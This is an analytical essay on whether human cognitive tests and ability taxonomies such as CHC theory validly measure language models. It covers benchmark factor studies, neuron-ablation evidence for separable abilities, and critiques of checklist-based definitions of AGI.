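Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

One practical worry is that people will trust a model because it passed an exam. A person who passes the bar exam has normally also learned not to cite court cases that don't exist, but a passing score doesn't predict this about a model. GPT-4 passed the exam, according to an earlier study, and a judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI had generated.

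They also think AI researchers could validate tests better than psychologists can. On one definition of construct validity, a test is valid if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Psychologists can seldom test that causal link directly, but AI researchers can retrain a model, change its training data or reorder the answer options, then check whether the score changes as expected.

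The strongest reply is that tests built for AI would not necessarily be invariant either. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law could raise a model's average without making it more capable in general. The same score can therefore mean different things even for two models, not just for a model and a person.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use human tests for a more modest purpose in *CogBattery*, as controlled experiments in which they compare errors as well as scores. They gave text versions of 13 classic psychology tasks to 54 open models. One was the n-back task, in which the test-taker watches a sequence and responds whenever an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Like people, the models responded more often to near-matches than to control items. But they also responded far more often than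 people do to ordinary items that didn't match anything, which suggests that something other than human-like confusion contributed to their errors. Reporting only the effect of near-matches would have made the models' results look human-like.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether grouping the tasks by the human ability they are meant to measure helped predict models' results. The human groupings predicted the results no better than random groupings of the same size.

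The AI researcher François Chollet took a middle position in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He warned that developers can study a human intelligence test, work out the solutions themselves and program them in. He proposed using the methods of psychological testing to build new tests of how well a system acquires new skills. His warning applies most clearly to studies that only report a model's IQ, but it leaves open whether a carefully adapted human test can still be informative.

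### Raven's matrices, hidden boxes and changing rules

Faiz Haznitrama, Faeyza Ardi and Alice Oh describe the NeuroCognition benchmark, one of the more careful adaptations of human cognitive tests, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks, with loadings from 0.77 (Humanity's Last Exam) to 0.94 (GPQA Diamond). They took this to suggest that standard benchmarks are largely redundant, and gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to isolate particular abilities. The ten included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed.

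In **Raven's matrices**, the standard test of fluid reasoning, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing and works out the rules behind the rows and columns. The image version had 140 puzzles with eight options each. For the text version, a program generated 200 grids of character strings that followed rules such as "the number of vowels rises by one along each row". Haznitrama and his co-workers argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning, because psychologists define fluid reasoning as independent of the medium.

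| | Text puzzles (multiple choice) | Image puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 22% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 10% |

Guessing would give a score of 12.5%. The models' image scores are averages over seven layouts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast were tested with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The human scores for the text puzzles come from nine people, and those for the images come from an earlier study.

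All three models beat people on text and do far worse on images. So whether GPT-5 has as much fluid reasoning as a person depends on the format, even on what is supposedly one test. Defining an ability independently of the medium doesn't make a test of it equally hard in every medium for everyone. In the terms used above, *α* changes with the format, in opposite directions for people and models.

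**The spatial working memory test** hides a token in one of several boxes. The player opens boxes one at a time until the token turns up, and it then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. A good player avoids boxes already found empty and boxes that have already held the token. The hard version has 12 boxes and two tokens, which makes 24 finds in all. The score is

(tokens found / tokens to find) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses).

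People normally have to remember what they have opened. Language models can't remember earlier turns unless those turns are in their input, so Haznitrama and colleagues showed them the full history of moves each time. They argue that this removes the storage part of working memory and leaves the part that uses and updates information.

To check this, Haznitrama and colleagues had 11 people play both with and without the history visible. Their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see the history, and the players blamed their errors on forgetting. Several models scored close to zero on the hard image version even when given the whole history. The researchers conclude that people struggle to maintain information, while models struggle to manipulate it.

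The results for the best models suggest that their main difficulty was getting information out of the image rather than manipulating it. On the hard image version, GPT-5 found every token but made about 38 avoidable errors in 99 guesses, for a score of 0.631. When the researchers added a text description to the image, its score rose to 0.989, and with text alone it was a perfect 1.000. The text contained nothing that the image didn't already show, so it shouldn't have helped so much if GPT-5 had been unable to manipulate the information. Difficulty manipulating information better explains the results of some weaker models, such as GLM 4.6V, which scored only 0.574 on the hard version with text alone.

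Adding text didn't help every model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.630 on the easy image version but only 0.256 when it also had text. In that condition, 39 of its 59 guesses named a place where there was no box. In the image versions, players named a box by its column and row rather than by number, so some of the gap between text and images may come from trouble with coordinates. Each model had only three runs per condition, and the runs varied a lot.

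**The Wisconsin card sorting test** measures how well someone adapts when a rule changes. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each match was correct. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The models did best on this test, and more of them reached the human range. Showing the history matters less here because it doesn't include the current rule. The weaker models often found the right rule but then stopped following it.

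Haznitrama and his co-workers also ranked the ten conditions of the box and card tests by how difficult they were for people and for each model. Only the rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close to the human ranking, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79, and the researchers attribute a "human-like cognitive sensitivity" to these two models. But the scoring could produce most of this agreement. A perfect player can score 1 on the box test but not on the card test, where finding each new rule takes some wrong guesses. People scored higher on each of the six box conditions than on any of the four card conditions. If a model did the same and its ranking was otherwise random, its correlation with the human ranking would be about 0.73 on average.

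The benchmark may also measure little that existing ones don't, since its overall score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The image version of Raven's matrices looks more promising, because it correlated at only 0.09 with that average and at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of visual puzzles. However, the 0.87 correlation is based on six models, and the published scores imply that it falls to about 0.65 without Gemini 3 Pro.

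### A single factor for creativity

Creativity is a useful test case because CHC theory has no broad ability of that name. Carroll put originality and the ability to produce many ideas quickly among the narrow abilities involved in retrieving things from memory. Psychologists still disagree about whether someone who is creative in one field is likely to be creative in another.

In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about 83 language models. They combined 67 existing text datasets into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour. In one task, the model must list ten nouns as different from one another as possible. In another, it must suggest how to free a stuck metal drawer with objects that include a pair of pyjamas and an ice cube tray.

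A single factor explained 81.5% of the variance across the six domains, with loadings from 0.87 to 0.94. The models also completed analogy puzzles based on shuffled alphabets, to check whether this factor was just fluid reasoning. After whatever those scores could predict was removed, the factor still explained 76.8%.

Removing the effect of the puzzle scores is a weak test, because they correlated at only about 0.53 with overall creativity. An 81.5% share implies an average correlation of about 0.78 between domains. By a rough calculation, that should fall to about 0.71 after the adjustment, which is close to what happened. A broad index of general capability correlated more strongly with creativity, at 0.77 by rank and 0.67 by the ordinary measure. Beaty and his co-workers didn't remove the effect of that index. By the same calculation, doing so would lower the average correlation to between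 0.57 and 0.65. Model size is another candidate for this adjustment, since it correlated at 0.69 with creativity among the 42 open models whose size is known.

Averaging also makes the factor look stronger, just as it raises the correlation between whole test batteries. Each domain score combines about 11 datasets, so a correlation of 0.24 between single datasets would be enough to produce the observed correlation of 0.78 between domains.

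A smaller comparison with people supports this reading. On five creative tasks, the scores of 80 models had an internal consistency of 0.64, against 0.42 for the scores of 201 people, which correspond to average correlations between tasks of about 0.26 and 0.13. Creativity seems more general in models than in people, but neither correlation is high enough to suggest a single powerful ability. The models also varied greatly in size and quality, which would raise the correlations between their scores.

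Other explanations seem less likely to account for the whole factor. Language models scored the answers in some datasets and might have favoured a particular style, but the factor also appeared in the datasets scored by fixed formulas, where it explained 73.6% of the variance.

A further experiment raises doubts about whether the scores measure ability. Beaty and colleagues told 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective" on the five tasks. The first instruction raised creativity scores by 1.4 standard deviations of the paired differences, compared with 0.34 for switching on step-by-step reasoning in a different set of ten models. They take this as evidence that the tasks measure creativity rather than reasoning. But an instruction can't give a model an ability it lacked, so the tasks must partly measure a propensity, which is how readily a model gives an unusual answer without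 being asked.

### Questions that people find easy

Much of the evidence comes from outdated models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions chosen to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure the five averaged 86%. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. For example, in one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few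 problems.

Among the 12 best models, failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the other three, even though all four supposedly require the same skill. This makes it hard to say that a model has or lacks an ability such as spatial reasoning.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Another model classified the errors, and a second model's classification gave 72%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 picture questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses. Models newer than those in the NeuroCognition study therefore still have trouble with images, although the problem is shrinking. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency was 8 percentage points lower on questions with images than on text questions, while the gap for Claude Fable 5.1 was 46 points.

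Visual processing is among the best supported of the human categories here. The visual questions group together, and they also respond differently from other questions to changes in how a model works. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 98% to 55%, while its consistency on visual questions fell only from 70% to 67%. The separability test requires this kind of evidence, in which one set of scores changes much more than the other.

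The exam also offers a fairly direct check on measurement invariance. If questions worked the same way in people and models, the same kinds of question should be hard for both, but human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64 across 19 types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

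The selection of questions probably exaggerates this reversal. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Text questions that a strong model fails are likely to be fiddly, such as listing every capital letter in a sentence, and people working without tools make mistakes on those too. Picture questions that a model fails can still be trivial for people. The human and model figures also come from overlapping but different sets of questions. Still, only a large distortion could turn a strong positive correlation into one of −0.64.

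### Whether equal scores show equal abilities

On this exam, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of questions correctly on a single try, and people answered 90.8% correctly on the one question per family that they saw. Their abilities differ despite the similar totals. Models lose most of their marks on pictures, while people do best on pictures and make more mistakes on rules and logic. The totals would therefore badly mislead an employer who needed someone to count stock from photographs.

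When a language model and a person get equal scores on a test, they have performed equally well on those questions, in that format, under those conditions. This shows equal ability only if there is separate evidence that the test works the same way for both. Equal performance is still often worth knowing about. If a firm wants text puzzles solved, it matters little whether GPT-5 solves them as a person would.

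Researchers could get better evidence by giving the same questions, in both text and pictures, to several hundred people and a wide range of models, then comparing people and models with the same total score. If different questions were still hard for the two groups, the test would not be measuring the same thing in both. The human samples of nine and 11 in the NeuroCognition study are far too small for this, and Kelly and his co-workers had only four people answer each question. Human results are now harder to get than model results, because a model can take a test thousands of times in an afternoon.

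## Whether separate abilities can be found inside a single model

Researchers can switch off a thousand parts of a language model, repeat a test and then switch the parts back on, which nobody could do to a person. Such experiments examine how a single model works. Correlations between test scores don't show this, even if the test is perfectly fair, because they describe how models differ from one another.

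### Differences between models and structure within one

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that a general factor of intelligence derived from comparisons between people does not show what is at work inside any one person. Such a factor supports only the claim that if the tester had picked someone lower on it than Einstein, the IQ score would have been lower. Inferring that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent commits the fallacy of division, which assumes that whatever is true of a group is true of its members. Even a thousand replications of the general factor, they write, would not show that it played any causal role in Einstein's answers.

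They contrast intelligence with height. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man, so a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a hidden variable causes anything, it must do so within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credited him with making clear how strong the assumptions behind hidden-variable models are.

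The psychologist Peter Molenaar generalised the argument in 2004. Results from many people at one moment match results from one person over time only if the process is ergodic, which roughly means that everyone follows the same rules and the rules don't change. MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, a guide to research methods, explains that he thought psychological processes were extremely unlikely to meet these conditions. A child who is learning doesn't meet the second condition, and neither does a language model in training.

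A made-up example shows how much the two levels can differ. Three models of different sizes each have one copy trained further on maths and another trained further on writing. Each cell gives the maths score, then the writing score.

| Model | Extra maths training | As released | Extra writing training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40, 20 | 30, 30 | 20, 40 |
| Medium | 60, 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Large | 80, 60 | 70, 70 | 60, 80 |

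The two scores correlate at +1 within any column, because larger models are better at both skills, and at −1 within any row, because extra training on one skill makes a model worse at the other. An analyst who pooled all nine versions would find a correlation of 0.60, higher than the average in a battery of human tests, and would conclude that the two skills go together. A developer who relied on this conclusion and trained a model on maths to improve its writing would make its writing worse.

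A model could have a distinct set of parts that handle grammar even if grammar tests don't produce a factor. If every model in a sample is equally good at grammar, there are no differences between them for a factor to explain.

Borsboom and colleagues point out that if 70% of people at some level of intelligence solve a problem, each of them may have a 70% chance of solving it, or 70% of them may always solve it and the rest never. Psychologists can't tell which, because people remember a question they have already seen. This part of the problem is easier with language models, which can answer the same question many times with no memory of earlier attempts. When Kelly and colleagues asked models the same easy questions repeatedly, the errors were concentrated in certain questions, which is closer to the second possibility.

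### How researchers look inside

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer has thousands of units, and each unit outputs a number called its activation. Researchers mainly use two methods to find the units that matter for an ability.

The first method, the localiser, comes from brain scanning. It compares activity on two kinds of material that differ in how much they require the ability being studied, such as sentences and strings of nonsense words, and picks out the units that respond most differently.

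The second, attribution patching, also asks whether a unit affects the answer. It uses pairs of inputs that call for different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Each unit's score is

(activation on the first input − activation on the second) × effect of the activation on the answer.

If a unit's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of activation raises the model's preference for "are" by 0.4, the score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A unit that responds to the plural but doesn't affect the verb scores zero.

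Researchers then ablate the chosen units (set their activations to zero or some other value) and see which test scores fall. Suppose arithmetic falls by 30 points and grammar by 5. The units may be used mainly for arithmetic, or arithmetic may be more fragile, so that any damage would affect it first. If ablating a different set of units lowers grammar by 30 points and arithmetic by 5, fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is their classic evidence that two abilities are separate.

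Half of such a pattern is much easier to find. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports that removing units one at a time from a small network that repeats words generally caused more errors on made-up words than on real ones. No set of units had the opposite effect when removed, so made-up words may just be harder. The evidence on language is better in people. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) recounts that patients with damage confined to the brain's language areas lose much of their language but can largely still calculate, reason and understand what other people believe.

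### Counterparts of three brain networks

AlKhamissi and his colleagues looked in language models for counterparts of three human brain networks: the language network, the multiple demand network and the theory of mind network. The multiple demand network becomes more active as tasks of many kinds get harder, and neuroscientists link it to fluid intelligence. The theory of mind network is involved in reasoning about what other people think.

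For language, researchers showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonsense words, all 12 words long, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. They then disabled these units in ten models. Disabling 0.125% of all units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while disabling the same number of random units had very little effect. The drop was consistent across the ten models. With 1% disabled, five models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" produced gibberish.

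The other two networks were much less consistent. To find reasoning units, the researchers compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Ablating these units did the expected extra damage to performance on difficult maths problems in only three of ten models. To find social units, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps, and this worked in four of ten models. Because they picked out these models by their results, a few of the successes could be due to chance.

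Even the language result is not a double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units fails at every task because it can't understand questions put to it in words. A patient with aphasia can do a written sum, but a language model receives even sums as text.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested the reasoning and social localisers on 16 models, five of which could also process images. Ablating the selected units did no more harm overall than ablating random units or the units that had responded least. On one maths benchmark, ablating the least responsive units did the most harm. On all three social benchmarks, ablating the maths units did more harm than ablating the social ones. This is strong evidence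 against the localisers, but it doesn't show that models lack separate reasoning and social abilities, because a unit can respond to a difference between two kinds of story without contributing to the answer.

### A 2026 study with 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues at MIT got much clearer results with attribution patching in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested six models, ranging from 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains that correspond to human brain networks. For each task, they listed the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most.

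The researchers measured the overlap between two tasks' lists of neurons as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, so two tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their listed neurons, and two tasks in different domains about 6%. When a computer grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

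They then disrupted the neurons for one task and measured the effect on every other task. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language (grammar, word categories) | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
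| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is a double dissociation for every pair among the first three domains. The result for social reasoning is in the same direction but is not statistically significant (p = 0.074). For example, the team asked a model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. The model got the physics right in faulty English without its language neurons, but got the physics wrong in good English without its physical reasoning neurons.

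In the MIT team's study, damaging a model's language abilities left its reasoning intact, although AlKhamissi and colleagues had said that such damage would disable everything. But the two studies located different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues located units that distinguish sentences from nonsense, which a model probably needs to read at all, whereas the MIT team's language tasks mostly tested finer points, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject.

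The size of the losses in the main experiment is hard to interpret because the neurons were given the activations they would have had if the opposite answer were correct, which pushes a model towards the wrong answer. In one model, the team also set the neurons to their average activation, which only removes their information. The loss in formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and in physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The damage was still greater within each domain than outside it, but the model kept most of each ability, and neurologists would have learned little from a stroke patient with a loss as small as the one in physical reasoning.

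The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, two tasks in the same domain share about 25% of their neurons and two tasks in different domains about 19%. By chance they would share 5%. So each domain seems to have a small set of specialised neurons, along with many others that contribute to nearly every task.

Another possible explanation is that tasks in the same domain are worded alike. Han, Andreas and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by the similarity of their text. The best text-based grouping scored 0.39 and the neuron-based grouping scored 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that can't do the reasoning tasks, and found that only language was separate from the other domains. These are good checks, but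 seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples, and some of the shared neurons may have been responding to the template.

If the result holds up, it supports a human taxonomy other than CHC theory. The formal domain combines arithmetic, which CHC theory places under quantitative knowledge, with logic, which it places under fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor also combined the two. Physical and social reasoning are not among the CHC broad abilities. Categories from brain scanning may therefore describe the inside of a model better than categories from test scores. This seems reasonable, since brain scans also measure internal activity.

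### Arithmetic and grammar in smaller models

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) separated the ability from the wording more carefully, in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. It compared circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's parts, and tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another.

The circuit for sums written in digits also worked well for the same sums written in words. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and for spelling it out were clearly different, although the input was the same. So the circuits depended more on the task than on the input. Circuits for arithmetic and for grammar mostly did not work for each other's tasks.

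One result fits human categories less well. To solve 6 + 2 * 5, a person has to see that 2 * 5 comes first. But in the models, the circuit for identifying the first step and the circuit for doing the sums could not fully perform each other's tasks. Kisako and his co-workers suspect that the models calculate in some other way, perhaps with a collection of rules of thumb. A model may therefore have a separate ability that matches a human category but is made up of quite different skills.

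They also warn that a small overlap does not prove independence, because a few shared connections may account for much of the performance. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mixture, with distinct circuits for different language functions in models that otherwise store language very redundantly.

### Whether training the matching parts helps

If an ability has its own parts within a model, training those parts should improve it efficiently. Bhandari, Chen and Gao tested this in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025), using three Llama-family models with about 7 billion parameters each.

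In one study, researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 label the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 datasets. They then stripped each model down to the weights most important for each dataset and recorded how much of each module (a whole weight matrix, with millions of numbers) remained. They combined the results to link skills to modules, and used an algorithm to group skills that relied on similar modules. The groups did not match the human categories of memory, executive function, language and social cognition.

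Next they fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a particular kind of material), training the modules linked to the relevant skills, a random selection of the same size, or all the modules. Training all the modules worked best. Training the matching modules changed the weights most but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training random ones.

This result and the MIT study's could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. The MIT team found the neurons for all four domains mixed in the same middle and late layers. Bhandari and colleagues treat a whole matrix as one part, so their method can't detect specialisation on that scale. The skill labels are another weakness. If the same questions need both reasoning and working memory, the two skills will be linked to the same modules even if a model handles them separately. Bhandari and colleagues have good evidence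 against large, specialised regions in these models, but not against small ones.

Fine-tuning can also show whether improving one ability changes others. The MIT team suggest that abilities are separate in models because training on one would otherwise disturb the rest. If so, training a model in arithmetic should leave its social reasoning much as it was. Some transfer does occur. Training in following instructions made Jin and colleagues' models better at hard maths, though perhaps only by removing something that had kept them from showing the ability. Burnell and colleagues inferred a trade-off from instruction tuning, but it did not hold up.

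A fairer test would train four copies of one model, each on a different domain, with the same amount of material. Researchers would then test every copy on all four domains, using question formats absent from the training material. If each copy improved mainly in its own domain, that would be a double dissociation based on learning instead of damage.

### Which evidence should count

The components that two tasks share are the weakest evidence for a natural division between abilities. The amount of sharing depends on an arbitrary cut-off, and the shared components may only process the layout of the question.

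Selective damage is better evidence, because it shows that the parts make a difference, but its effects are easy to measure badly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared how much removing single components harmed a model's reading and writing. It corrected for the overall severity of the damage, which many comparisons need to do because heavy damage harms everything. The paper still had to withdraw two of its own measures. One had appeared to show that reading and writing were linked, but only because the two scores shared a term.

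Selective improvement would be the most useful evidence for developers, who want to know what else will change when a model gets better at maths. It is also the closest to what separability means. Its drawback is that training teaches many things at once, including the test's format and a tendency to answer in a certain style.

A stronger objection is that an ability can be real without being located in any part of the model, so researchers don't need to find such a part to show that the ability exists. Engineers can measure and improve a car's fuel economy, though no part of the car contains it. Fluid reasoning might likewise depend on how all of a model's parts work together. In that case, ablation studies would find no part responsible for it, and it would be wrong to conclude that the ability did not exist.

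That is correct, so a failed search proves little. But if an ability is separate from others, it must be possible to change it separately, wherever it is in the model. Kelly and colleagues reduced a model's reasoning without having to locate a single neuron, and this hurt its answers on maths and rules far more than its answers on pictures. A double dissociation would also require a change that hurts the answers on pictures far more. Blurring the pictures could do this, but it would be weak evidence because it would damage the questions rather than the model's ability to see.

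Like the general factor, height has no specific location, but Borsboom and colleagues accept it as a cause because it works the same way within a person as between people. Researchers could check whether the general factor also works the same way within a model as between models. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, and researchers could give all these copies the same tests. Nearly every score will rise as training goes on, so researchers should look for departures from that trend and check whether a model that suddenly improves at maths also improves at reading, as the correlation between those scores across models would suggest.

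## Human taxonomies as yardsticks for general intelligence

A taxonomy of human abilities can serve as a checklist for testing AI systems. Researchers write tests for each category and see which ones a system passes. The results are informative even if nothing inside the system corresponds to fluid reasoning or working memory. Similarly, an examiner can test a human driver and a self-driving car on the same list of manoeuvres, although the two steer in very different ways.

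A structural claim goes further and says that the system's own abilities divide the way the taxonomy does. Someone who makes this claim about memory expects a model that fails three memory tests to fail a fourth, and expects one improvement to help with all four. To support those expectations, they need evidence that the abilities within a category group together and are separable from those in other categories. For CHC theory that evidence is mostly missing, since its categories failed the statistical test on benchmark scores. A checklist doesn't need such evidence, so one can consistently accept CHC theory as a list of what a human-level system should be able to do and reject it as a description of language models.

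*AI Evaluation* (2014) remarked that the broad abilities of CHC theory seem to correspond to subfields of AI, such as reasoning, learning and perception. However, those subfields reflect how researchers divide up their work, and a single language model now covers most of them.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC theory into a checklist for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. McGrew, the CHC theorist, is a co-author. The checklist has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. The table gives a sample task for each ability and the points that GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) received.

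| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words into alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
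| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

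The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good result on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They advise graders to reword test questions in case a developer has trained the model on them.

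GPT-5 missed 43 points, 22 of them in the three memory categories. It got nothing for storage because it couldn't keep what it learned between conversations. In retrieval, both models produced ideas fluently but lost all four points for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts). One sample question for hallucinations is about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never happened.

According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six of the 16 abilities in one version of CHC theory, all of them physical or sensory. They say they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That seems reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but it means "human-level" covers fewer abilities than the term suggests.

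Other items on the list require more than a human can do. Three of the ten points for visual processing go to generating images and short videos, and no adult can produce a video of somebody typing without a camera or a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which is more than a college degree requires. They didn't give the tests to a sample of people, so nobody knows what a typical well-educated adult would score.

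A strength of the scheme is that CHC theory fixed most of the categories in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system therefore can't pass by doing well on a convenient selection of tasks. The paper also notes that the definition doesn't separately require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions, which is different from covering many areas. It finds the definition unclear about whether a result counts if the model needed a helpful prompt.

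### How the weights decide the total

Equal weighting makes the total depend on how the categories are divided, even though it looks neutral. Suppose a model scores 80% on nine of the ten abilities and zero on long-term memory storage, for a total of 72%. The table shows what this total and GPT-5's become when one category is split or merged and the resulting categories are again weighted equally.

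| Categories | Number | Invented model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 72% | 57% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 9 | 76% | 61% |
| Memory storage split into its three parts | 12 | 60% | 48% |
| General knowledge split into its five subjects | 14 | 74% | 66% |

The choice of categories can also change which of two models ranks higher, even if their answers stay the same. A model that scored 70% on everything would trail the invented model by two points under the published scheme, but would lead it by ten if memory storage counted as three categories.

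CHC theory can't determine which version is right, because its own list of broad abilities has changed over time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore separates the origin of CHC theory from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI. A century of research on people lends support to the list of categories, but not to the 57% score, which depends on those later decisions.

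The weights inside each category are also unequal. A system earns four points for transcribing speech and one for planning, although poor planning would probably make an assistant less useful than poor transcription would.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the scheme a flat checklist and objects that some failures matter more than others. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage gets the same nine points as one that scores 90% on knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds thinks a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence, while a slow one may not. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They call their weights one of many possible configurations and warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside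 the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that penalises unevenness. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the category scores, the generalised mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest categories. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so the geometric mean is used there. Fourati averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores only 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati notes that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support for the measure, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of a checklist are different quantities.

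The 24% also depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A zero in any category would make the total zero whenever *p* is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Giving GPT-5 1% for memory storage instead would raise its total to about 36%. Raising storage to 30%, as Fourati does for an imagined successor, would raise the total to roughly 55%, while the plain average would rise by only three points. Fourati is right that strengths don't always make up for weaknesses, but with this measure a single category can almost entirely determine the total.

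### When a checklist turns into a diagnosis

Hendrycks and colleagues move from a checklist to a claim about how abilities are structured when they explain the uneven profiles. They write that models rely on "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, developers use a very long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) in place of long-term memory, and models search the internet to make up for unreliable recall. In their view, these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality.

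Judged against a checklist, an assistant that reads its notes and correctly recalls yesterday's conversation has done what the user asked. Reading the notes counts as a contortion only if a system ought to have separate working and long-term memories, as people do. Hendrycks and colleagues also make the practical argument that long contexts take a lot of computation, and they expect this approach to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated information. But a test that lasted for weeks could check for that failure directly, without assuming which kind of memory the system used.

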